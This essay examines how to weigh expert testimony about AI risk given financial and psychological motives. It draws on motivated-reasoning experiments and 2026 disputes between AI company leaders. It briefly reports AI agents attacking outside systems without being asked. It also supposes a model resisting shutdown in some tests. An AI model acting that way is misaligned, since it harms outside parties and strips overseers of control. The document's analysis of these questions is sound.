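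These gaps suggest that money matters, but a likelihood ratio also requires knowing the right answer. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) comes closer to supplying that. It examined reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain, and two researchers classified the conclusions without knowing who had funded the reviews. Reviews with ties to the food industry found no clear link in five of six conclusions, compared with two of twelve for reviews without such ties. The later and larger trials it cites support a link. If there is one, the industry-tied reviews missed it 83% of the time, close to the 85% I gave the spokesman. Even if such reviewers always said "no clear link" when there was none, their ratio could not exceed 1.2, which would lower a 10% estimate only to about 8.5%. But six conclusions are a very small sample, and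 nutrition may be a poor guide to AI.

Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers without industry money might have been the biased ones. *Is There an Academic Bias against Low-Energy Sweeteners?* discusses "white hat bias", in which people distort research to serve ends they think righteous. It suggests, admittedly as guesswork, that nutrition academics gain little by siding with industry and risk stigma and exclusion from expert committees if they do. An AI researcher on a university salary could feel similar pressure to raise alarm, so having no financial stake isn't enough to earn someone the disinterested expert's ratio of 4.

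### Why many witnesses may count as one

If three disinterested experts reach their views independently and all say "safe", the legislator can multiply their three ratios of 4 to get 64, which takes her estimate below 0.2%. This is why long lists of signatures are impressive, but the multiplication is valid only if the signatories are independent in the right way.

Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence for his opinion, however many of them there are. Goldman shows that the same holds for a follower who adopts the guru's opinion only, say, 40% of the time, provided he is just as likely to adopt it when it is false as when it is true. A second expert adds evidence only if she has some chance of avoiding the first expert's mistakes, for example by running her own experiment or looking hard for flaws in his reasoning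 before agreeing with it.

This problem can arise even when nobody copies anyone else. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody can misapply. Even if they have never met, a million of them saying "male" is no better evidence than one of them saying it, because anyone who knew the method could have predicted that they would agree. Scientists at five AI companies who all judge safety by the same benchmark are in a similar position, even if the companies compete fiercely.

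A shared motive can make agreement predictable too. Suppose the legislator thinks there is an even chance that a company's culture makes all its staff say "safe" whatever they find, and that otherwise each of them judges independently and is as reliable as the disinterested expert. If one employee says "safe", her estimate falls from 10% to about 7%. If she asks ten and they all say "safe", it falls only to about 9%, so the ten are less persuasive than the one. Ten people judging freely would all say "safe" only about 11% of the time even if AI were safe, so unanimity mostly suggests that they aren't free to disagree. If one of the ten dissented, the other nine would be far more convincing, because she would know the company's culture wasn't dictating their answers.

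The tobacco industry produced agreement of this kind deliberately. Bero, in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, quotes notes from a 1988 meeting that describe Philip Morris's plan for teams of scientists in key countries, each organised by a national coordinator and American lawyers, "to keep the controversy alive" about second-hand smoke. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, later counted 106 reviews of the subject, 39 of which concluded that passive smoking was harmless. Authors with tobacco-industry affiliations had written 29 of those 39.

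Some philosophers think this reasoning goes too far. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle behind Goldman's discounting is not true in general, and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey points out that a student who copies a classmate's exam answer may first have judged her to be reliable, which is some reason to trust the answer. Barnett replies that the evidence comes from the student's judgement of his classmate, which would count just as much if he then fell ill and missed the exam. Barnett agrees that a copier who checks the answer can add evidence. If the classmate is right five times in six and the copier would catch half her mistakes, their agreement raises the chance that the answer is right from 83% to about 91%. So colleagues and friends can still support each other's testimony if they would have noticed and mentioned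 an error.

### Who gets heard

Listeners can be misled even when every speaker is honest, because the speakers and facts that reach them have been selected. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If he had decided beforehand to report those three flips, the chance that the coin favours heads is 89%. If he was reporting every head, the other seven flips were tails and the chance is about 6%. If he was picking any three heads he could find, it is about 59%. His report is the same and true in all three cases, so a listener has to know how he chose what to report.

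Yudkowsky warns against using a speaker's motive as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. Someone who knows the best case for her own side can't assume that more evidence for it exists. Selective evidence is most dangerous to people who are new to a subject and have heard only one side. Courts try to avoid this danger by giving each side an advocate, so that somebody has a motive to present each piece of evidence.

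In the dispute over AI, one side may have had far more advocates. In *Motivation gaps*, titotal (2024), a blogger sceptical of AI risk, asks why so much criticism of effective altruism is hostile and lazy. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and some of its members work on AI risk.) The essay begins with a man who hears a polished case for God from missionaries at his door and waits for the atheists to visit. They never do, because few atheists care enough to knock on doors, so he looks online and finds crude jokes.

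A student who looks into AI risk may have a similar experience. People who think extinction is likely have a strong reason to write books, raise money and prepare answers to objections, while those who think it unlikely mostly work on other things. According to titotal, AI safety had around half a billion dollars in funding, while almost no organisation existed to argue that the risk was small. The critics who did write often had some other reason, such as political hostility, dislike of the people involved or the fun of mocking them. The student therefore finds careful professionals on one side and sneering critics on the other, and concludes that the professionals are right.

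Motivated people can be correct. titotal gives the example of the people who believed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, who cared more than those who thought it was no big deal, and were right. This is compatible with the argument, which is about how much the student can learn from the contrast in quality. Suppose she would find polished alarm and shoddy scepticism 90% of the time if AI is dangerous and 80% of the time if it is safe (these figures are also illustrative). Finding them should raise a 10% estimate that AI is dangerous only to about 11%. The motivation gap gives her no reason to go below 10%, so sceptics can't use it as evidence that AI is safe.

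One weakness of the argument is that some hostile critics of AI safety devote years to the subject, so a lack of motivation can't explain all the hostility. A critic who wants to stop a law may also reasonably decide that ridicule will work better than a careful paper. The climate change debate shows that the less worried side can become well organised when policies threaten somebody's revenue. titotal expected AI companies to start funding sceptics once regulation threatened their profits, so the gap the essay described in 2024 may not last.

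titotal suggests imagining how strong the neglected side's case would be if it had a hundred full-time advocates. That is hard to do honestly, since anyone can imagine excellent arguments for what they already believe. Another of the essay's suggestions, giving extra attention to good sceptical articles, makes sense as a way of choosing what to read, but an article doesn't become more likely to be right because it is rare. The best suggestion is to pay people to study the question after choosing them without regard to their views on AI. It deals with the selection directly, and doesn't require anyone to guess what the missing critics would have said.

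### When the listener can check the argument

So far the legislator has had to rely on people's word, but a speaker's motives matter much less if he gives her an argument she can follow and check. *Argument Screens Off Authority* explains why with the example of a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is running. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who can see the sprinkler running should put it at 90%, and learning that it is night shouldn't change that estimate, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

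Expert opinion can work the same way. True claims tend to have good arguments for them, and experts who see those arguments tend to believe the claims. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist, though a motive makes that evidence less reliable. A listener who has the full argument no longer needs that evidence. Yudkowsky is among the best-known pessimists about AI, but readers can check his reasoning about the sprinkler without trusting him on anything else.

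He recognises that this has limits. A listener who can't follow an argument still relies on authority, and one who can may not know about counterevidence that an expert would have spotted. Bero found that industry-sponsored studies tend to favour the sponsor, although their methods are not consistently worse. A reader could therefore find no fault in the published methods and still be misled by how the researchers framed the question or by results the sponsor withheld.

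Most arguments about AI mix premises that outsiders can check with premises that they can't. Goldman calls these exoteric and esoteric statements, and thinks esoteric ones make up much of what experts say. Suppose a company argues that its model is safe because it refused every dangerous request in 10,000 published tests and because those tests resemble real use. An outsider can count the refusals herself, so she should accept the count despite the company's motive. But unless she knows a lot about how people misuse models, she has to take the company's word that the tests are realistic, and she should discount that premise because of the company's motive.

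Goldman thinks a novice can also learn from watching experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't judge the answers. But Goldman warns that coaching can make speakers seem better informed than they are. The motivation gap makes answering objections an even less reliable sign of knowledge, because a movement with full-time staff will have prepared answers to objections that a part-time critic is raising for the first time.

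## The motives alleged on each side, and what experiments show

The discounts applied to the spokesman and the campaigner depend on the assumption that a motive changes what people say. People who accuse others of wishful or fearful thinking usually treat this as obvious. Psychologists have tested the assumption with card games, electric shocks and invented studies of the death penalty, and the effects they found are real but less consistent than the accusations suggest.

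### What each side says about the other

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who runs the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists motives for alarm in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter, The Batch. He writes that frightening people about AI can attract investors, because a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. It also gets attention for a person or company and lets developers and legislators present themselves as saviours. Some people could profit by lobbying for rules and then selling help with compliance, and large developers gain if those rules burden their competitors.

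Ng also describes how alarm could grow without anybody planning it. He has seen people make a mild statement about AI's dangers, get praise or attention for it, and say something stronger the next time. After a few rounds, they feel obliged to stay consistent with their earlier statements.

Some people who take the danger seriously admit that their own side has other motives, such as loyalty to their group and the wish to be proved right after years of warning. They add that members of the public may fear AI simply because they fear change. Sceptics also mention the appeal of believing that the world is about to end or be transformed, because that belief makes a person's work seem enormously important.

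A matching account of why people dismiss the danger, written for an online forum, consists of five stories about invented characters. A manager at a technology company is counting on AI to pay for a house and his daughter's education, so he avoids thinking about the risks and tells himself that his work will make the world better. An eminent scientist learned as a child to cope with distress by denying its cause, and he gets angry when a journalist asks about extinction. A young researcher hears these two speak confidently at a conference and skips her slides on extinction for fear of looking foolish. A podcast host can't picture how a catastrophe would happen. A programmer finds the people who warn about AI so irritating that he stops listening to their arguments.

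Ng supports his account with his own observations and a link to one backer of a Californian AI safety bill who, he says, had a conflict of interest. The observations may be accurate, but someone who sounds more worried each year could be responding to applause or to that year's new models, and an onlooker can't easily tell which. Ng also assumes that the dangers are unrealistic, which is the point in dispute. He concedes that a particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he prefers to argue about policies on their merits. He also declares his own loyalties to the AI community and to open-source software.

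The five stories are even weaker evidence, because their author made them up. They illustrate how a motive could work, but not how often it does. The author grants that there are rational arguments for dismissing the danger but doesn't discuss them. Two of the characters don't clearly have a wish that distorts their beliefs, because the podcast host has a weak imagination and the young researcher mainly hides what she thinks. One reader recalled a real case, in which the arguments for doom had seemed fairly convincing but the conclusion "just sounded silly", though this is one person's memory of an opinion they have since given up. Science fiction could also have the opposite effect, since someone who has watched enough films about murderous machines may find the danger too easy to picture.

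Critics of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work, said they couldn't trust its founders' arguments that AI is unlikely to be catastrophic, because the founders had a financial interest. Others answered that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, depends on donors who fear AI. Both sides could reply that their opinions came before the money. One of Mechanize's founders pointed out that he had been publicly sceptical of the danger since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company, and Yudkowsky was making dramatic predictions about technology long before anyone paid him much for them. As in Ben's case, money may still help to sustain an opinion that it didn't produce.

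Many people also have motives that pull in both directions. Plenty of people who warn about AI are technology enthusiasts who think a safe version could cure diseases and perhaps save their own families, so they have good reason to want to hear that it is safe. You therefore can't predict from a list of someone's motives which way their beliefs will lean, and it takes experiments to find out how strongly any of these motives affects belief.

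### How a wish can influence a conclusion

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where she wants a particular answer. Kunda argued that both kinds of goal affect reasoning by influencing which memories, beliefs and rules of reasoning a person uses.

Kunda's example is a student who wants to believe that he will do well in his studies. He remembers more of his successes than his failures, and he may construct a theory about why someone with his personality is bound to succeed. The conclusion seems to him to follow from the evidence. He doesn't notice that he has recalled only part of what he knows, or that he could have justified the opposite conclusion if he had wanted to. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she takes from earlier researchers. An engineer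 who hopes her model is safe might likewise remember the faults her team caught, and a campaigner might remember the ones it missed.

Kunda also thought this influence has a limit. People try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they give up the conclusion they want if they can't. Motives should therefore matter most where the evidence supports several readings, as much of the evidence about future AI does.

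Critics argued in the 1970s that every experiment on motivated reasoning could be explained without motives. For example, an engineer whose last four models turned out harmless may expect the fifth to be harmless because of her experience rather than her hopes. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to randomly assign people a reason to want a particular conclusion.

Kunda reviewed evidence that people think more carefully when they expect to have to justify their judgements to others. In experiments by Tetlock, this expectation reduced bias only if people were told they would have to justify their judgements before they saw the information. Telling them afterwards, but before they gave their answer, had no effect. If the same is true of experts on AI, urging a witness to be objective at the start of a legislative hearing comes too late, because the witness first saw the evidence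 years earlier.

### Whether people expect what they want

People usually expect the candidate or team they support to win. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's predicted that their candidate would win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, cite these figures and explain why they don't demonstrate wishful thinking. Voters may like a candidate and expect him to win because of what they know about him, or they may come to support him because he looks likely to win. The same weakness affects the surveys showing that company staff worry less about AI than safety researchers do.

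Krizan and Windschitl therefore looked only at experiments in which the researchers had decided which outcome people would want. In the most common design, a participant sees a pack containing a known share of picture cards and predicts whether the next draw will be one. Picture cards win points or money in some rounds and lose them in others. In a 1951 experiment, when one card in ten was a picture card, nearly half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. Adults showed a much smaller difference: 61% of their predictions favoured the marked card when it won points, and 48% when it lost them.

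Across twelve samples with 841 adults, the odds that people predicted an outcome were about 2.3 times as high when they wanted it as when they didn't. For example, if 40% of people would predict that a card will be drawn when it loses them money, about 60% would predict it when it wins them money. This substantial effect disappeared when researchers asked for a probability or a degree of confidence instead of a yes-or-no prediction. Across nine such samples, the average difference was 0.01 standard deviations, and half of the individual results were in the pessimistic direction.

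One likely reason is that people who know that half the cards are marked can simply answer "50%". Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe that way, so experiments on less artificial events are more relevant, but there are few of them. In five of them, with 409 people, wanting an outcome raised its estimated probability by 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists count as small. For example, members of arbitrarily chosen darts teams rated their own side's chance of winning 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did.

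Wanting to win didn't always make people more optimistic. In a trivia contest that Krizan and Windschitl ran, participants stood to earn more if their teammate beat someone from another team. They were too optimistic about their teammate's chances in easy categories such as fast-food chains and too pessimistic in hard ones such as baroque music, as if they had forgotten that the opponent would also find baroque music hard. Averaged over all the categories, wanting their teammate to win had no effect on their optimism.

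These results suggest asking people for probabilities, because "we'll be fine" may reflect a speaker's hopes more than "3%" does. The results may also understate the bias in arguments about extinction. Krizan and Windschitl think that people restrain their wishes when they know that events will soon prove them right or wrong. A card player finds out within seconds. But if someone underestimates the risk of extinction and it happens, no critics will be left to confront him, and someone who overestimates the risk can say for decades that the danger is still to come.

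Expertise may not protect people either. Massey et al. (2011) propose that experience helps people tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones but also gives them more material for justifying the predictions they prefer.

### Judging patterns under threat of a shock

Most of those experiments offered people something pleasant to hope for, but *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) used the threat of something unpleasant. In the first of its five experiments, 60 people in Amsterdam each wore an electrode on one wrist. A striped patch appeared on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and they had to say whether it tilted left or right, with a cash prize for a correct answer. In some rounds a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a painful shock within the next eight seconds, and in others a right tilt did. Their answers did not affect whether the shock came,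 so they could gain nothing by answering wrongly.

People who would rather not believe that a shock is coming should misjudge the tilt linked to the shock more often than the harmless tilt. Participants identified the harmless tilt correctly 72.3% of the time and the threatening tilt 68.6% of the time. Engelmann and colleagues ran the later experiments online, replacing the shock with a loss of money and varying the task.

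| People | Task | What was at stake | Extra accuracy on the harmless or better-paid pattern, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | One tilted patch | Electric shock | 4 |
| 221 | One tilted patch | Losing money | 17 |
| 426 | Eight patches in a row | Losing money | 4 |
| 407 | More blue or more red dots | Losing money | 8 |
| 300 | Tilted patches | Losing money | 14 |
| 300 | Tilted patches | Failing to gain money | −5 |

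When people could lose money, they made more mistakes about the bad patterns and fewer about the good ones. They did no worse overall, so fear was not simply distracting them. In the first experiment they also stated how confident they were, and their confidence was skewed in the same direction by about as much. This is a stronger result for probability judgements than Krizan and Windschitl found in games of chance.

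Ambiguity increased the bias in each of the first four experiments. With the electric shocks, the bias was about 2 percentage points for tilts that were easy to see and about 8 for those that were hardest to see. This supports Kunda's idea that people believe what they want only as far as the evidence lets them.

Paying people more to be accurate did little to reduce their bias. Engelmann and colleagues raised the prize for a correct answer by as much as 200 times. People took longer and said they were concentrating harder, but on average they were just as biased. The exception was the task with dots, where participants had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. The 9% who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias, while those who never counted were right 73% of the time. A strong desire to be right didn't remove the bias unless people could act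 on it by getting better evidence.

The size of the threat also had little effect on bias. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made people more anxious, but it increased their bias by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. This suggests that a person with ten times as much at stake may not be far more biased, contrary to what critics tend to assume, although losing £5 is a poor stand-in for losing a career.

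The last two rows of the table come from a single experiment, in which both groups could expect to finish with the same amount of money. One group started with £16 and could lose 50 pence at a time, and the other started with nothing and could gain 50 pence at a time. Only the first group showed wishful thinking. The second leaned slightly towards pessimism, perhaps as a form of insurance, because someone who says she saw the pattern that pays nothing could still win the accuracy prize if she is right.

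If this carries over to AI, relief from dread is a more plausible source of false reassurance than the hope of getting rich. But an engineer who already owns valuable shares also has something to lose. So does a campaigner, who might lose his job, his standing and his sense of purpose if AI turned out to be safe. The same mechanism could make him misread good news, while his fear of catastrophe pushed him towards hope. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

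### The dispute over good and bad news

In experiments published in 2011 by the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues, people estimated their own chance of suffering misfortunes such as cancer, saw how common each one is, and then estimated again. They changed their estimates more when the news was better than they had expected than when it was worse. If people generally do this, the public could read a balanced series of reports about AI and still end up too hopeful.

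Engelmann and colleagues note that critics think ordinary rational updating could produce the same pattern. Suppose a woman believes the average chance of lung cancer is 10%, and puts her own at 5% because she doesn't smoke. She then learns that the average is really 7%. This is good news for her, so she should lower her estimate. But a researcher who compares 7% with her 5% will record it as bad news and conclude that she ignored it. Burton and colleagues, who are among the critics, later reported the same lopsided updating for events that were neither good nor bad, where hope could hardly be the cause. Sharot has replied that the bias survives when researchers correct for such problems.

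Unlike Engelmann and colleagues, who assigned the shocks at random, the researchers in these experiments did not randomly assign what participants wished for. Until someone settles the dispute over Sharot's result, it is a weak basis for claiming that optimists about AI discount bad news.

### When fear raises the estimate

In the shock experiments, people who dreaded an outcome became less likely to recognize that it was coming. Critics of alarm usually claim the opposite, that frightened people exaggerate danger, and good evidence supports this too. In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a newspaper story about somebody's death and then estimate how often people die from various causes. The story raised their estimates for every cause, including those unrelated to the story, and a cheerful story lowered them. Jennifer Lerner and colleagues surveyed nearly a thousand Americans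 in the months after the September 2001 attacks, prompting some to dwell on their fear and others on their anger. The frightened group gave higher estimates of future risks than the angry group.

The findings are compatible because the emotions have different sources. A participant who is waiting for a shock can feel better at once by deciding that the patch tilted the harmless way. A newspaper reader can't relieve her gloom like that, and it affects her judgement of things she wasn't thinking about when it began. Both could happen to the same person. A woman who has just lost her job might overestimate the danger from AI because she is already frightened, and a year later underestimate it because the subject has become unbearable. The result for anger also fits the programmer who can't stand the people who warn about AI. His irritation could make the danger seem smaller to him as well as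 making him stop listening.

Some people also expect the worst to protect themselves from disappointment, which psychologists call defensive pessimism. Engelmann and colleagues measured this with a questionnaire and found that high scorers tended to show less wishful thinking. The link was weak, and it was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded people who had found the instructions hard to follow. People who reported more anxiety tended to show more wishful thinking, but that link was just as weak. Anxiety is therefore a poor predictor of whether someone will overrate or underrate a danger.

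Pessimists sometimes suggest that gloom helps them see clearly. Psychologists call this idea depressive realism, and Moore and Fresco's *Depressive realism* (2012) combined 75 studies of it, covering 7,305 participants. The effects were small and depended on how the researchers measured them. In studies that had an objective standard of accuracy, the effect was only about 0.03 standard deviations. Low mood doesn't appear to make people much more accurate, so a forecaster's gloom is not a reason to trust the forecast more.

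### Harder questions for unwelcome evidence

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) describes the experiment that most closely resembles an argument about AI. The researchers chose 24 firm supporters of the death penalty and 24 firm opponents from 151 Stanford students. Each of the 48 read about two studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't, together with criticisms and replies. The researchers had invented both studies, and they varied which method went with which conclusion so that neither always had the better one.

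Students rated how well each study was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that favoured deterrence an average of 1.5 and the other study −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3, respectively. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become more opposed to it. This shift in opinions became famous as an explanation of why facts make people disagree more.

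Only the first result has held up well. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment with 118 people and found almost the same uneven ratings. But they point out that the original researchers had no comparison group, because everybody received mixed evidence, and that they relied on people's own reports of how their views had changed. When researchers measure opinions before and after, the two sides don't move apart. Guess and Coppock also randomly assigned other participants different amounts of evidence for and against, and both supporters and opponents shifted their views in the direction of the evidence they received. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, likewise concluded that genuine polarisation happens but is infrequent.

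People can rate an unwelcome study as poor and still learn something from it. Rating it lower than a welcome study isn't always a sign of wishful thinking, either. A doctor who reads that a familiar drug has no effect will reasonably check the methods more closely than if the study had found the expected effect, because surprising results are more often mistaken. Similarly, firm supporters of the death penalty presumably thought they had good grounds for their view before they read any of the studies.

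Extra scrutiny becomes a problem when the initial view is poorly founded, because it then protects that view. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested a remedy in two experiments. Asking people to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had come out on the other side reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Suppose a model lets its operators switch it off in 97 of 100 tests. An optimist calls this encouraging, and a pessimist says the tests were too easy. To apply the remedy, the optimist would ask whether he would have trusted the same tests if the model had resisted 97 times, and the pessimist would ask whether she would then have complained that they were too easy.

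The remedy has also worked on experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which a number that people have just heard pulls their own estimate towards it. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less affected by it. Someone who has just heard a colleague give a p(doom) of 40% could likewise list reasons why that might be too high and reasons why it might be too low before giving their own.

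Experts need such remedies as much as anyone. The psychologist Kahan says in *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether it supports the conclusion they find exciting, even when reasoning slowly and deliberately. He adds that people who notice motivated reasoning only in those who disagree with them may be engaging in it themselves.

### What a critic can infer about a particular person

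In the first four experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, people correctly reported a harmless pattern 78.1% of the time and a threatening one 69.8% of the time, on average. They therefore reported "harmless" about 2.6 times as often when that was true as when it was false. With the same overall accuracy but no bias, the ratio would have been about 2.8. By the calculation used for the spokesman, a legislator who starts with a 10% estimate of the danger should lower it to 4.1% if a witness with this bias says "safe", compared with 3.8% if the witness is unbiased. If the biased witness says "dangerous", she should raise it to 26%, compared with 24% for an unbiased one.

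A bias of this size would justify only a small discount, and it couldn't explain why one expert says 1% and another says 50%. But biases about AI might be much larger. Participants in the experiments had to look at the pattern, whereas people outside the laboratory can avoid evidence, as Gowers did when he put off reading about extinction. People at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, are often reluctant to take the test for it. Small biases could also accumulate over a career if each one influences what a person reads next and whom he talks to. Engelmann and colleagues warn that their effects varied too much with the setting to predict the size of the bias in any particular case.

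Direct evidence about AI is limited because Field's survey couldn't separate bias from self-selection or knowledge. A better test would give engineers and campaigners the same report on a model's safety, with the result reversed for half of them at random, and ask them to rate the quality of the research. It could also measure each person's anxiety, shareholdings and friendships beforehand, to find out which of the alleged motives predicts ratings that depend on the result.

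Even a clear result from such a test would describe groups rather than individuals. Most participants in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments showed some wishful thinking, but others showed the reverse. These differences were fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.5 between a person's bias in one half of the rounds and their bias in the other half. A critic who knows only that an engineer owns shares, or that a campaigner is frightened, therefore doesn't know whether that person tends towards wishful thinking or its reverse.

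## The 2026 warnings from AI companies: timing, independent witnesses and personal cost

We can't tell from experimental averages what motivates a particular executive, but we sometimes can from his record. In the autumn of 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the public opposite things about the danger from AI, and each ran a company that stood to gain a lot if people believed him. Four questions help in judging both men. Did the speaker hold the belief before he had an incentive to? Do people without the incentive share it? Has he lost anything by holding it? Does it change when his interests change?

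### From a resignation to a stock market listing

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to start a safety nonprofit, as seeing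 a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

Amodei responded, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, took this as a sign that the two men had never disagreed about the facts. A few days after the resignation, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow how quickly they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems that summer without being asked to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and a limit on the pace, and that governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

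Huang responded in a CBS interview later that month. He said there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, and that those warning of it must have "ulterior reasons". He added that he didn't know their motives, though Hong also quotes him offering one: "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." A slowdown would threaten Nvidia's chip sales.

Anthropic's shares began trading in November. Less than two weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for legislation and reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

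### What the critics allege

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when the warnings came, and sceptics concluded that the warnings served the companies' commercial interests. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three versions of this charge. Two are that the warnings are hype and that they distract from present harms. The third and most popular is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. If legislators decide that only a few large, well-connected firms can be trusted with AI, those firms lose their competitors.

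Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested saving money as a motive, since spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. This fits poorly with the theory that the warnings are hype, which assumes that a frightening race helps the companies sell their products.

Huang's remark about existing laws has some basis. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, and competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. But Huang also said the companies were "not asking for more laws", when Amodei is asking for them.

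Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, makes a better case than any of these because his argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions, writing that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit two quarters in a row, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

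On this view, self-interest influences which remedy a company proposes for the danger. Amodei wants the government to require every company to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. Karpf also expects the evaluators to be ineffective. Bank supervisors have power because the government places them in the banks and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers around them earn will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited Enron before the company collapsed in a fraud.

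Amodei answered part of this objection in the November essay. He asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for a government power to block both commercial releases and training inside companies. Karpf could still say that such a law would suit Anthropic better than most of its competitors. Amodei might sincerely not notice this, just as Kunda's student did not notice that he had remembered only his successes.

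### Views on record before the money

Alexander thinks all the stories of a corporate plot are clearly false, partly because of the dates. On 27 October 2013, Amodei debated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others how to deal with the danger from superintelligence. A 62-page document of the debate survives. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and Amodei did not work in technology. In July 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he mainly worked on safety, in a team that was then just himself and Christiano. He feared that companies would race one another and neglect safety, and he hoped to make them cooperate. The same year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI companies form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body.

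These records rule out the simplest form of the charge. Amodei was already discussing this worry eight years before he founded Anthropic, so the company can't have caused it. The 2017 interview matters more than the 2013 debate because it contains an early form of what he proposed in 2026. The debate shows that he took the subject seriously, but he could have done so while thinking disaster unlikely. Safety was already his job by 2017, so he had some reason to want people to think it important, but he had no company to promote.

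Two of Amodei's current beliefs are newer. One is that now is the time to slow down. He writes that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, and that he changed his mind over the last few months. The other is that a careful company reduces the danger by building the most advanced models itself. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls this "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. Amodei says this idea led to the founding of Anthropic, so the belief and the business date from about the same time. The belief is reassuring, although his overall message is alarming, and it is the part of his view that his interests favour most.

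Huang's quoted remarks do not go back nearly as far. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". Nvidia was already making enormous sums from AI by then, so the date can't clear him of wishful thinking. It doesn't count against him either, because people who find an idea silly seldom write a 62-page discussion of it, which makes early scepticism harder to document than early worry. Some sceptics can still pass this test. The Mechanize founder did, because he had publicly doubted the danger before he planned a company.

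### People with less to gain

Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside. His main evidence is a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that the survey covered people who had published at leading AI venues, and Alexander writes that most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

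The same phrase appeared in the 2023 round. One version of the question asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to have that result, with no deadline. Kestin and Soares report that the mean answer to this version was 16.2%, about three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. "Over half said at least 10%" can therefore suggest more agreement than there was.

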